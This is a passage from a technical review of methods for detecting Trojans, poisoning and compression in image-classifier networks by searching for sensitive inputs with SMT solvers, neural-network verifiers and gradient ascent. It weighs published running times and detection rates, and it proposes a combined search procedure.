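The solver must also handle products of unknown weight changes and activations, which remain even after it has settled every ReLU. These products require methods for polynomials, which are much slower than those for linear conditions. The owner can avoid the products by replacing each weight change δ with the lower end of its range.

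The 2021 paper does not make clear whether δ was free, so it is unclear whether its experiments contained such products. Docena and colleagues assign their query to the logic QF-NRA (quantifier-free non-linear real arithmetic), which would fit an unknown δ. But they also describe ReLUs as non-linear, so they may have chosen the label for that reason.

### The direct runs

Docena and colleagues first gave the whole query to Z3 on a laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. They then trained five larger networks on the same traffic signs, simulated a Trojan in each, and repeated the query with the same settings.

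Z3 solved the smallest network (30-20-10) in 71 seconds. It also solved the 50-30-10 network, but Docena and colleagues give the time only as "4", without a unit, so the figure is not usable as a measurement. Z3 ran out of resources on the other four networks (40-20-20, 50-30-20, 60-40-20 and 90-60-30).

Docena and colleagues identify ReLUs as the bottleneck, but Z3 solved a network with 90 ReLUs and failed on one with 80. The size of the last hidden layer separates the results better, since both solved networks have ten neurons there and the others have 20 or 30. Docena and colleagues also remark that larger layers near the output hurt most. This would be expected if δ was unknown, because each neuron in the last hidden layer would then add a product to the query. Six runs are weak evidence, though. If two of the six had succeeded at random, the chance of it being these two would have been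 1 in 15.

### Guessing what each ReLU will do

Docena and colleagues handle larger networks by guessing in advance how most ReLUs will behave. The owner can use the training data to count how often each neuron passes its value on. A sensitive input is a slightly altered natural image, so the ReLUs will probably respond to it much as they do to other natural images.

The paper illustrates the count with a network of two hidden layers, five neurons each, and 1,000 inputs. Here the neurons stand in order of predictability, which is the share of inputs on which a neuron shows its more frequent behaviour:

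| Neuron | Passes value on | Outputs zero | Program fixes it as | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, no. 1 | 377 | 623 | zero | 62% |
| Layer 1, no. 4 | 295 | 705 | zero | 70% |
| Layer 2, no. 1 | 744 | 256 | passing | 74% |
| Layer 1, no. 2 | 220 | 780 | zero | 78% |
| Layer 1, no. 3 | 196 | 804 | zero | 80% |
| Layer 1, no. 5 | 828 | 172 | passing | 83% |
| Layer 2, no. 4 | 898 | 102 | passing | 90% |
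| Layer 2, no. 2 | 901 | 99 | passing | 90% |
| Layer 2, no. 3 | 0 | 1,000 | zero | 100% |
| Layer 2, no. 5 | 1,000 | 0 | passing | 100% |

The search then works as follows:

1. Fix every ReLU to its more frequent behaviour. For a passing neuron, the program replaces h = max(z, 0) by h = z and adds the condition z ≥ 0. For the others it writes h = 0 and z < 0.
2. Run the solver. If it returns "sat", stop.
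3. Otherwise, restore the true ReLU of the least predictable neuron that is still fixed, and run the solver again.

Any input found this way is genuine, because the added conditions ensure that the real network behaves as assumed. The first round covers one combination and each later round covers twice as many as the one before, so the tenth covers 512. The order of the neurons limits which inputs the guesses exclude. Fixing the first neuron in the table at zero rules out 38 per cent of the training inputs, while fixing the last one as passing rules out none.

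But the count treats each neuron separately, and the most frequent behaviours need not occur together. If the ten neurons were independent, about 14 per cent of inputs would match all ten guesses. With 60 independent neurons, each 85 per cent predictable, only one input in 17,000 would match all 60 guesses. Real neurons are correlated, so the share may be higher, but the first round could still require a combination that no image produces. The owner could instead fix each ReLU to its behaviour on the start image v₀, so that at least v₀ satisfies all the fixed conditions. Docena and colleagues did not try this.

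The guesses can also exclude the inputs the query is meant to find. A sensitive input has to activate the neurons whose output weights the attacker raises. If such a neuron usually outputs zero, the program fixes it at zero, and it contributes nothing to the logit change. The third neuron in layer 2 output zero on all 1,000 inputs, so the program would release it in one of the last rounds, even though no ordinary image in the sample can test the weight it feeds. An owner who suspects that particular weights were changed could leave the neurons that feed them free from the start.

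### What the running times show

With 20 seconds per round, the profiling method solved five of the six networks, in 36 to 264 seconds. It ran out of resources on the largest, which has 25,051 weights and biases. Docena and colleagues also repeated the search with 60 and 120 seconds per round. The last column of the table below is calculated from their totals by subtracting the full time allowed for every round before the successful one.

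| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Successful round | Total seconds at 20 / 60 / 120 per round | Left for the successful round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-20-10 | 60 | 6 | 111 / 312 / 612 | 11 / 12 / 12 |
| 40-20-20 | 80 | 4 | 65 / 185 / 365 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| 50-30-10 | 90 | 14 | 264 / 784 / 1,564 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| 50-30-20 | 100 | 12 | 230 / 670 / 1,330 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
| 60-40-20 | 120 | 2 | 36 / 75 / 135 | 16 / 15 / 15 |
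| 90-60-30 | 180 | none | out of resources | – |

The time did not increase steadily with network size. The second-largest network took the least time, perhaps because the assumed attack raises 30 per cent of the output weights. That is six weights when the last layer has 20 neurons but only three when it has ten, so more neurons can contribute to the same logit change. But the 50-30-20 network also has six such weights, and it needed twelve rounds.

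The last column suggests that every unsuccessful round ran to its time limit without an answer. Longer limits didn't help, because the same round succeeded each time and took the same 4 to 16 seconds. An owner could keep the limit short, or run several rounds at once, since no round needs the result of another. With enough processor cores and memory, running the rounds at once would take about 11 seconds for the smallest network instead of 111, which would be faster than the direct run.

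The early failures also cast doubt on the idea that ReLUs were the main obstacle. The first round leaves no ReLU undecided, yet on the 60-40-20 network Z3 spent 120 seconds on a single combination without reaching an answer. If the weight changes, δ, had been known numbers, that round would have been one set of linear conditions on 196 pixels, so the likelier obstacle is the products of δ and the activations. Another possible obstacle is Z3's use of exact fractions, which can become very long when weights with many decimals pass through several layers. Repeating the first round with known numbers in place of δ would show which explanation is right, but Docena and colleagues report no such run.

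Unknown weight changes (δ) would also explain why a less restricted round finished in seconds after a more restricted one had run for two minutes. The earlier rounds may have had no solution. To prove that, Z3 has to rule out every combination of input and δ, whereas it needs only one example to return "sat". If so, an owner would gain more by removing δ from the query than by guessing the ReLUs.

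### Whether the search is complete

PyRAT's developers describe their verification program as complete for ReLU networks because, given enough time, it always returns a true or false answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Docena and colleagues say their algorithm is also complete, because in the worst case it examines every combination.

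The algorithm as printed does not do this, because its loop runs the solver before releasing each neuron. With ten ReLUs, the tenth query runs with nine of them released. The program then releases the last one, leaves the loop and returns "unsat" without another query, so it has examined only 512 of the 1,024 combinations.

The program can return a wrong answer, as the toy network shows. Suppose x is smaller than y in most training inputs, so the program fixes h at zero. Its only query then requires h ≥ 0.5, so it fails. The program releases h and returns "unsat", although x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 is a solution. One more query after the loop, with every ReLU released, would correct the error.

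The printed algorithm also has no step for handling a round that times out. A timed-out round returns "unknown", which rules nothing out, but the algorithm would end with "unsat" even if every round timed out.

Only an "unsat" from the last query, which releases all the guessed ReLUs, can show that no such input exists. That query covers everything the earlier rounds covered, so their results aren't needed. But it is the same query that exhausted Z3's resources on four of the six networks. Guessing the ReLUs can therefore help the owner find an input sooner, but it doesn't make it easier to show that there is none.

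The rounds also repeat work, because each one includes all the combinations from the round before. If a round returned "unsat", the next could skip those combinations by requiring the newly released neuron to do the opposite of what it usually does. This would not have helped in the reported runs, because the earlier rounds apparently all timed out and so ruled out no combinations.

### Programs built for neural networks

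Z3 treats a ReLU like any other if-then-else, whereas neural network verifiers, which read ONNX and VNN-LIB files, are designed around ReLUs. A verifier returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. For a sensitive-input query, the counterexample would be the input the owner wants.

Reluplex, from 2017, is an SMT solver with ReLU as a basic operation. It begins with values that satisfy the linear conditions but may violate some ReLUs, such as z = −1 and h = 2. It repairs the violated ReLUs one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repairs keep failing. Its developers later built a successor, Marabou. Docena and colleagues suggest fixing the most predictable ReLUs with their own method and leaving the rest to Reluplex, but leave the experiment to future work.

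Most of the leading programs now combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation calculates limits on every neuron that hold for all permitted inputs, much as Weng and colleagues calculate limits for uncertain weights. Branch and bound splits a ReLU into two cases when the limits are too loose to decide the question.

For example, suppose an attacker raises both output weights of the two-neuron network by 0.1, and the owner wants an input that moves the logit by at least 0.12. The input must satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.2, with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

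Each neuron's weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, so each output is at most 1. That limits h₁ + h₂ to 2, which decides nothing. A straight line above each ReLU gives a better limit:

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂) / 2

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2

Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. If the owner had asked for 1.6, the program could have returned "unsat" at this point. For 1.2 it has to split:

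- If the first neuron outputs zero, h₁ + h₂ equals h₂, which is at most 1. The program can drop this case without deciding what the second neuron does.
- If the first neuron passes its value on, the limit is still 1.5, so the program splits the second neuron too. If that one also passes its value on, the sum is 2x₁ − 1. If it outputs zero, the sum is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Neither can exceed 1.

The program only had to rule out three cases instead of four to show that no input reaches 1.2. This saves more work in larger networks, since ruling out a case with 40 undecided ReLUs eliminates 2⁴⁰ combinations at once.

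The limits also identify ReLUs that need no split. If a neuron's weighted sum stays positive for every permitted input, its ReLU always passes the value on. Docena and colleagues obtain similar information from training data, but a neuron that was active on 1,000 training images may still be inactive on an altered one. Calculated limits cover every permitted alteration. They rule out more splits when the owner permits only small changes to each pixel. Smaller changes therefore make the query easier to solve, and they also make the input harder to recognise as a test.

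Results from the 2026 verification competition, reported by Ladner and colleagues, indicate how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a counterexample by gradient search and then propagates bounds, but never splits. It answered 92 of 186 queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while three programs that do split answered all 186.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the limits and works on many cases in parallel on a graphics card. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, is closer to an SMT solver because it also records which combinations of choices led to a contradiction. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written by Claude Code, an AI coding tool that Vibecheck's developers used over two months.

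### What verifiers can handle now

Verifying the collision-avoidance networks, known as ACAS Xu, has become faster since Reluplex. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per query, and PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 queries, excluding start-up time.

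Across the main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries correctly and one wrongly. The next table gives its results on five sets of networks:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per query | Counterexample found | Proved impossible | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 47 | 139 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | about 30 s | 127 | 25 | 28 |
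| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 33 | 127 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | up to 480 s | 36 | 0 | 9 |

The fully connected classifiers most resemble those of Docena and colleagues. They have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons each, which gives them nearly ten times as many ReLUs as the largest traffic-sign network on which Z3 failed. The VGG-16 network has the same architecture as the face recogniser that He and colleagues used for their gradient search. α,β-CROWN needed less than half a minute for most of the 18 queries about this network, and about 18 minutes for each of the last three. The comparison with Z3 is not entirely fair, because α,β-CROWN ran on a server with a graphics card.

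A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a query is. Some queries about VGG-16, a large network, alter only one pixel, so most ReLUs can't switch between active and inactive. For another part of the competition, the proposer picked 60 queries about image classifiers for variety, including some that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to answer in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60. The traffic-sign classifiers restrict weights or internal values to +1 and −1, and no program proved any query about them impossible to satisfy.

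Most of the competition's queries test whether a small change to an image can alter its label. Others test whether a controller keeps a system stable, whether an output always rises with an input, or whether predictions for a power grid stay within its physical limits.

Nobody appears to have published a run of a sensitive-input query on any of these programs. Ladner and colleagues describe no queries of this kind. The closest candidate is `isomorphic_acasxu_2026`, an undescribed set that seems to compare pairs of networks. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries in the set, with a limit of about 100 seconds each, and found an input in four cases.

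Roy and colleagues mention a related problem, proving that a network behaves the same near a given input after retraining or a reduction in precision. The proof fails if the program finds a nearby input on which the two networks' outputs differ by more than the permitted amount. If an owner has a particular modified network in mind, that input is a sensitive input for detecting it.

If only the output weights change, the query needs only N and an extra output neuron whose weights are the lower bounds of the assumed changes. The query is then much like the competition's image queries, with a range for each pixel and linear conditions on the outputs.

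The main difference could be how much each pixel may change. Several of the competition's image benchmarks allow each pixel to move by 1/255 to 8/255 of the brightness scale. Docena and colleagues let the solver alter every pixel and report no limit on how far. If an owner allows changes of only a few brightness levels, the problem is of a kind these programs often solve. If each pixel may range from black to white, far more ReLUs stay undecided, and the competition results give little idea of how long an answer would take.

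## Using the two searches together

An owner can use both gradient ascent and a solver. Gradient ascent is much faster, so the case for adding a solver depends on how often gradient ascent fails to find sensitive inputs that exist. Nobody appears to have measured this. Docena and colleagues did not run gradient ascent on their own networks, and He and colleagues did not use a solver.

Researchers have compared the two kinds of search on the similar problem of finding adversarial examples. Finding an adversarial example and finding a sensitive input both involve altering a natural image within limits until a fixed network's response meets a condition. If tampering changes only the output weights, both conditions are linear in the last hidden activations A. An adversarial example needs one logit to exceed another, and a sensitive input needs l · A ≥ ε̄, where l lists the smallest assumed weight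 changes.

### How often gradient search misses

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how close a gradient search comes to finding the smallest alteration that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label. The experiment tested ten images, with nine wrong labels for each, on a handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons. For each of the 90 combinations, a gradient search looked for the smallest alteration that produced the wrong label. The solver Reluplex then looked for smaller ones until it had determined the minimum to within 0.001 of the brightness scale.

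Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches when the size of an alteration was measured by the largest change to any pixel. In those 38, the gradient search found alterations with an average size of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a second network, trained to resist adversarial examples, Reluplex finished 81 searches, and the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. For both networks, the minimum was on average about 12 per cent smaller than the gradient search's result, but in many cases it was 30 or 40 per cent smaller. These figures leave out the searches that Reluplex could not finish, where the gap may be different.

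The gradient search missed the true minimum because it stopped at a local optimum. It found the minimum when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first steps helped little. If an owner's search gets stuck, starting from another photograph may therefore work better than randomly nudging the same one.

A search that finds a slightly larger alteration than necessary still succeeds if that alteration is within the limit. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compared an exact method with projected gradient descent under a fixed limit. The exact method assigns each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, then passes the resulting problem to a standard optimisation program. Projected gradient descent is the same kind of search as projected gradient ascent, but it lowers its objective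 instead of raising it.

The next table covers four digit classifiers of the same design, each trained to resist changes up to the limit shown. The exact method gave a definite answer for all 10,000 test images. The counts come from the published error rates and exclude images that each network misclassified unaltered.

| Largest change per pixel | Images with an adversarial example | Found by gradient search | Missed |
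|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 43% |

The exact method found an adversarial example wherever the gradient search did. The gradient search missed more of them as the limit on the size of the alteration grew, although the networks also differed from row to row. Tjeng and colleagues found that the gradient search was far more likely to miss when the smallest successful alteration was close to the limit.

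The exact method also left some cases unresolved on other networks. On one classifier with 500 ReLUs, it proved that 14.36 per cent of images were vulnerable and that at most 30.81 per cent could be. It reached the time limit of 1,200 seconds on most of the unresolved images.

### Evidence from 2026

The 2026 verification competition allows a more recent comparison, because the basic entry SuperSimple finds inputs only by projected gradient descent. Ladner and colleagues list results for SuperSimple and the winner, α,β-CROWN, on 16 sets of queries. In total, SuperSimple found 1,007 inputs and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. One set of easy queries about sentence classifiers accounts for 662 of each total. Without that set, SuperSimple found 345 inputs, 81 per cent of the 425 that α,β-CROWN found.

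| Queries | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 126 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 33 | 33 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 |
| Logic puzzles | 34 | 50 |
| Power-grid predictions | 0 | 6 |
| Planted solutions | 0 | 45 |

Gradient search did almost as well as the winner on the image classifiers, which most resemble the networks in the sensitive-input papers. It failed elsewhere partly because some queries were designed to resist it. The proposers of the power-grid queries, for example, adjusted them until a simple gradient search no longer found solutions.

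A gradient search can struggle when inputs must take exact values, as in the logic puzzles. Each network encodes a logical formula, and a valid input must make the formula true using only the values 0 and 1. SuperSimple found 34 of the 50 solutions, and the judges penalised it for 14 other answers. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the penalties, but a gradient search can easily end at 0.999 instead of 1. SobolBox, which combines sampling with numerical optimisation and does no exact search over the ReLUs, found 49. It has a special mode for such problems that tries only rounded values. An owner whose network takes categories as input may therefore need a search limited to valid category values more than they need an exact solver.

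The planted solutions follow a method from *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). They trained small networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen point near each of a set of inputs, and the right answer wherever a gradient search looked. They then ran a much stronger gradient search, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted point it found. This left 206 points in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right answer, so the regions of wrong answers around them were tiny.

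Exact programs also had trouble finding these points. On three of the nine network designs, none of the seven program versions that Zhou and colleagues tested found any planted points with 100 seconds per query. The 45 that α,β-CROWN found in 2026 suggest progress, but the α,β-CROWN team had proposed that year's set, which used different networks.

### What carries over to sensitive inputs

These comparisons show that gradient search usually finds an input that meets the conditions, but can fail even with restarts, mostly when few such inputs exist. The same should hold for sensitive inputs, because local optima and tight limits cause these failures. The percentages are unlikely to carry over.

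An owner has an easier task than someone measuring robustness. Tjeng and colleagues needed an answer for every test image, while an owner needs only a few good inputs and can start from any photograph. If a search missed 43 per cent of the time and the misses were independent, searches from five photographs would all fail about 1.5 per cent of the time. The misses may not be independent, though, because the same inactive neuron could cause them all. The owner also trained N, so nobody has hidden sensitive inputs in it like the points Zhou and colleagues planted.

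Other differences make the owner's task harder. In the adversarial tests, the search optimised nearly the same quantity that decided success. An owner who maximises ‖A‖² but needs a large l · A optimises a different quantity and may miss more often. Docena and colleagues also require the altered image to keep its original label, a restriction absent from most adversarial tests.

### Why verifiers try a fast search first

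Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers often begin with a gradient search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, which takes more computation. Several entries in the 2026 competition, including SuperSimple, did something similar. NNV tried a fixed number of sample inputs before moving through increasingly exact methods. Agate ran a gradient search and an exact search in parallel.

Running the fast search first makes sense because it takes little time and one valid input settles the query. On the first few aircraft queries that had a solution, α,β-CROWN took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Proving that a query had no solution mostly took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. The gap would be much larger on queries that take minutes to prove.

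If the fast search fails, however, the query remains open. SobolBox still treats some failures as proof, answering "unsat" if the range of outputs it has seen excludes a solution. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On one set of image generators, other programs found 12 inputs. SobolBox found 10 and received two penalties, presumably for declaring that the other two didn't exist.

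Even when a fast search fails to settle the question, its result can also narrow an exact search. Carlini and colleagues gave Reluplex the distance found by gradient search, so it only had to search smaller distances. Repeatedly halving the range from 0.042 to 0.001 takes six queries, compared with ten when starting from the full brightness scale. Likewise, an owner who raises ε̄ to find the strongest possible input can start from the logit change that gradient ascent reached.

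### A combined procedure

Nobody appears to have tested the procedure proposed below on sensitive inputs. Steps 1 and 2 follow what the verifiers do, and step 5 adapts Docena and colleagues' method. Steps 3 and 4 have no direct source. The procedure assumes that tampering changes only the output weights.

1. Run gradient ascent on l · A from several natural images, with a penalty for each broken condition.
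2. Round the pixels to permitted values, run N on each result, and check every condition in the query. If an input passes, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the best result and note which ReLUs pass their values on and which output zero. Fix them all that way and let a linear-programming solver maximise l · A under the remaining conditions.
4. If the maximum is below ε̄, or no input meets the conditions, repeat step 3 with the results from the other starting images.
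5. If that fails too, release a few ReLUs and give the query to an exact solver. Release more in each round, and finally all of them.

The check in step 2 has to use the original conditions, not the penalties, because a query with no solution can gain one when its conditions are relaxed. The 2026 competition allowed no tolerance on the input conditions for this reason. The owner should also check the file that will be stored, not just the numbers in the search program. Agate had a bug in the code that processed the inputs it found, and the judges counted 955 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid input.

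Step 3 works because, with the ReLUs fixed, the pixel limits, the original label, the lower bound on the logit and the condition l · A ≥ ε̄ are all linear. A linear-programming solver can then find the best input that meets these conditions and shares the chosen ReLU pattern, or show that none exists. It can correct an input that narrowly violates a condition, or improve one if gradient ascent stopped too early. If an input is already the best for its pattern, only a different pattern can give a better result.

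The pattern in step 3 comes from an actual input, whereas Docena and colleagues guess patterns from training data. At least that one input therefore satisfies all the ReLU conditions, although it may break some of the owner's other conditions. It also already produces a large logit change, so it is less likely than an average photograph to leave the important neurons inactive.

The two-neuron example shows both repairs. Its neurons are h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and the owner needs 0.05h₁ − 0.1h₂ ≥ 0.03. Suppose also that x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1.7.

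- **A broken rule:** gradient ascent with a weak penalty ends at (0.88, 0.84), where the sum is 1.72. Both neurons pass their values on, so step 3 replaces them by x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂. The best permitted input with this pattern is (0.85, 0.85). It obeys the rule and moves the logit by at least 0.035.
- **A wrong pattern:** gradient ascent starts at (0.3, 0.4), where both neurons output zero, and doesn't move. With both fixed at zero, the logit cannot move at all, so step 3 fails. If the owner releases the first neuron, the solver can return (0.8, 0.8), which moves the logit by at least 0.03.

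In the second case, releasing only the second neuron would not help because its activity only lowers l · A, even though it is closer to switching, with a weighted sum of −0.1 against −0.3 for the first. It is therefore sensible to start by releasing inactive neurons with a positive entry in l. In a deeper network, the owner may also have to release neurons in earlier layers that hold these neurons at zero. The earlier neurons with weighted sums closest to zero are natural candidates, since a small alteration can switch them.

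If hidden weights change by known amounts, the owner can use the same steps with the target logit's change in place of l · A. Step 3 then has to fix the ReLUs in both N and N', because the two networks may have different activation patterns on the same input.

As before, only an "unsat" from the last round of step 5, with every ReLU released, rules out a suitable input.

### When one method is enough

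Gradient ascent alone is the sensible choice for a large network when the only conditions are a pixel range and a distance limit. It can handle networks such as VGG-16 in seconds per input, and a failed search only has to be rerun from another starting image. Even step 3 takes a lot of computation at that size, because every ReLU adds a condition to the linear program.

A solver is worth using from the start when the network is small and the input must meet constraints that gradient search handles badly, such as categories, if-then rules or a required set of active neurons. The owner also needs a solver to find out whether any input can meet the conditions, for example before giving up on a photograph or loosening a distance limit.

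For networks in between, the number of undecided ReLUs is a better guide to the exact method's running time than the total number of ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues tested two digit classifiers that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel for both, the first had about 121 undecided ReLUs per image, and the exact method took 3.5 seconds on average. The second had about 546 and took 136 seconds. An owner can calculate the bounds and count the undecided ReLUs before starting a long run. If there are too many, the owner can tighten the pixel limit, though this may exclude every suitable input.

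## Testing the inputs before relying on them

Both searches rely on assumptions about how an attacker changes the weights, and a real attack may not match them. The owner can test the inputs by making tampered copies of N and counting how many the inputs reveal.

### Inputs found by a solver

Docena and colleagues simulated a Trojan in each of their traffic-sign networks and measured how much it changed the stop-sign probability on the input Z3 had found. The table gives these changes for the direct query and for the search that guesses ReLUs from training data. A dash means Z3 ran out of resources.

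| Hidden layers | Direct query | With guessed ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 30-20-10 | 0.0744 | 0.1234 |
| 40-20-20 | – | 0.8342 |
| 50-30-10 | 0.0595 | 0.3520 |
| 50-30-20 | – | 0.0249 |
| 60-40-20 | – | 0.9859 |
| 90-60-30 | – | – |

All seven shifts exceed the threshold of 0.01, and the smallest, 0.0249, is about 2.5 times the threshold. Each input had to keep its speed-limit label in N, so its original probability was below 0.5. The two largest shifts must therefore have changed the label, and even an owner who sees only labels would have noticed them. The smallest shift could change the label only if the original probability was above 0.475.

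A shift of 0.9859 in probability means the logit rose by at least 9.9, although the query required a rise of only 1. The input may have exceeded that requirement, or the Trojan may have changed the weights more than was assumed in the query. Docena and colleagues do not report how much their simulated Trojans changed the weights, so the results don't show how weak a Trojan could be and still move the probability by 0.01.

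Seven successes are also too few to estimate a miss rate. If they were independent trials, the upper limit on the true miss rate would be 35 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They involve only five attacked networks, and for five trials the upper limit is 45 per cent. The paper reports one result for each network size and search method, and leaves attacks other than Trojans to future work.

There is also no comparison with ordinary images. By Docena and colleagues' threshold calculation, if a Trojan raised the logit for the unaltered speed-limit sign by 1, the network's output would change by 0.0131, which is enough to count as tampering. The sign might therefore have revealed some of the Trojans without any search. Running it through each attacked network would have shown whether it did.

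### Inputs found by gradient ascent

He et al. tested their inputs on a Trojan, two kinds of poisoning, and compression to 8 bits. They picked a few inputs from a pool of 500 by maximum active-neuron cover and counted an attack as detected if the top label changed on at least one of them. The table shows how often the chosen inputs missed an attack, averaged over 10,000 repeats.

| Attack | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 8 inputs |
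|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the face network | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as 100 km/h | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% | 0.04% |

*VerIDeep* reports that, for the first kind of poisoning, two ordinary images detected the attack 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for two randomly chosen sensitive inputs. Adding noise to the images, rotating them or distorting them improved detection, but none of these changes matched the sensitive inputs.

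Choosing inputs for their combined coverage also helped. If each of eight inputs independently missed compression 48.93 per cent of the time, all eight would miss it 0.33 per cent of the time. The measured rate was 0.04 per cent, about an eighth of that, so the chosen inputs tend to detect compression that others in the set miss.

These figures don't measure the share of tampered networks that escape, because the repeats vary the inputs but not the attacks. He and colleagues don't say how many networks they tampered with, but they list one success rate per attack, which suggests one network each. In an extended experiment with 100 million repeats, they report that it takes 31 chosen inputs, or 502 ordinary images, to bring the miss rate for compression down to one in 100 million. That rate is the chance that a random draw of inputs misses a given compressed network, not the share of compressed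 networks that would escape.

Even the draws can't have been fully independent. Generating 10,000 fresh pools of 500 inputs would take about half a year at 3.2 seconds per input, so the repeats presumably reused stored inputs.

In *VerIDeep*, He and colleagues added random noise to some of the weights of a single-layer face recogniser. When the noise affected 1 per cent of the weights, the test detected more than 95 per cent of the changes. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large for most trained weights, so the result shows that the inputs can detect sparse changes but is only weak evidence that they can detect small ones.

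In the other experiment, an attacker who knows the method makes sensitive inputs from the intact network and trains the tampered network on them, hoping that the owner's inputs will no longer reveal the tampering. He and colleagues found that this made detection more likely. One input's miss rate fell from 12.26 to 4.82 per cent for the first kind of poisoning, and from 2.20 to 0.02 per cent for the second. They explain that the extra training moved the network further from the original. Bai and colleagues ran a similar attack on IBSF, their method based on near-ties between classes, but there it helped the attacker slightly. The 1,000 inputs used in the training no longer revealed anything, and the detection rate of fresh inputs fell by about 10 per cent.

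### What the provider returns

The results above use only the top label. *VerIDeep* also tested interfaces that return more than the top label. The next table gives the share of attacks that a single input missed under each output format. The Trojan figures come from the 2019 paper and the others from the 2018 version, whose label-only figures differ slightly from those above.

| What the provider returns | Trojan | Stop sign misread as any sign | Compression |
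|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 5.93% | 12.32% | 49.71% |
| Top three labels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Top probability, two decimals | 0.43% | 11.24% | 50.21% |
| All probabilities, one decimal | 0.21% | 11.24% | 45.93% |
| All probabilities, two decimals | 0.00% | 11.24% | 28.79% |

For the Trojan, using probabilities rounded to one decimal place cut the miss rate from 5.93 to 0.21 per cent. This helped much less with the traffic signs, because most of the probabilities were so small that they rounded to zero both before and after the attack.

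With compression, checking a rounded top probability did worse than checking the label alone. The gap widened with two inputs, when the probability check missed the compression 30.08 per cent of the time and the label check missed it 15.32 per cent of the time. He and colleagues explain that most top probabilities rounded to 100 per cent in the compressed network. But the interface returns the label as well as the probability, and an owner who checks both will detect at least as much as one who checks only the label. They must therefore have compared only the probabilities. The owner should raise the alarm if either the label or the probability differs by more than the permitted amount.

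Checking the top three labels worked best, with a single input missing no tampering under any of the four attacks. However, if the second, third and fourth classes have almost equal scores, a harmless rounding difference could change the list. An owner who uses this format should keep only inputs on which the gaps between the top four logits are much larger than the benign deviation.

### A less favourable measurement

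A November 2026 study tested the same kind of input on many more tampered networks. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, combined three image classifiers with three datasets, which gave nine reference networks. They made 30 modified versions of each, five for each of six types of change:

- **Last-layer fine-tuning** retrains the last layer gently, stopping once the prediction on a test image changes or after 5,000 steps.
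- **Targeted attacks** make the network mislabel one chosen image while preserving its other answers.
- **BadNets** inserts a Trojan with a checkerboard trigger by retraining the whole network.
- **Bit flips** alter at most five stored bits, chosen to disturb few predictions.
- **Quantization** stores the weights in 4 to 8 bits.
- **Pruning** sets the smallest 5 to 40 per cent of the weights to zero.

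They then ran 500 inputs from each fingerprinting method, and 500 genuine images, through every modified network and counted how often the top label changed. They made the inputs for the He and colleagues method, called "He-type" below, with an adapted version of the released code. SDBF, which favours steep parts of the boundary between classes, had the most label changes on average of the five methods.

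| Change to the network | Genuine images | He-type inputs | SDBF inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.24% | 0.01% | 21.36% |
| Targeted attack | 0.86% | 18.88% | 18.95% |
| BadNets | 6.44% | 30.61% | 79.42% |
| Bit flips | 2.33% | 0.03% | 48.01% |
| Quantization | 21.09% | 18.76% | 66.39% |
| Pruning | 11.61% | 9.68% | 62.04% |
| Average | 7.1% | 13.0% | 49.4% |

The He-type inputs have nearly twice the average flip rate of genuine images, but the whole advantage comes from targeted attacks and BadNets. For the other four types of tampering, the labels of genuine images changed more often.

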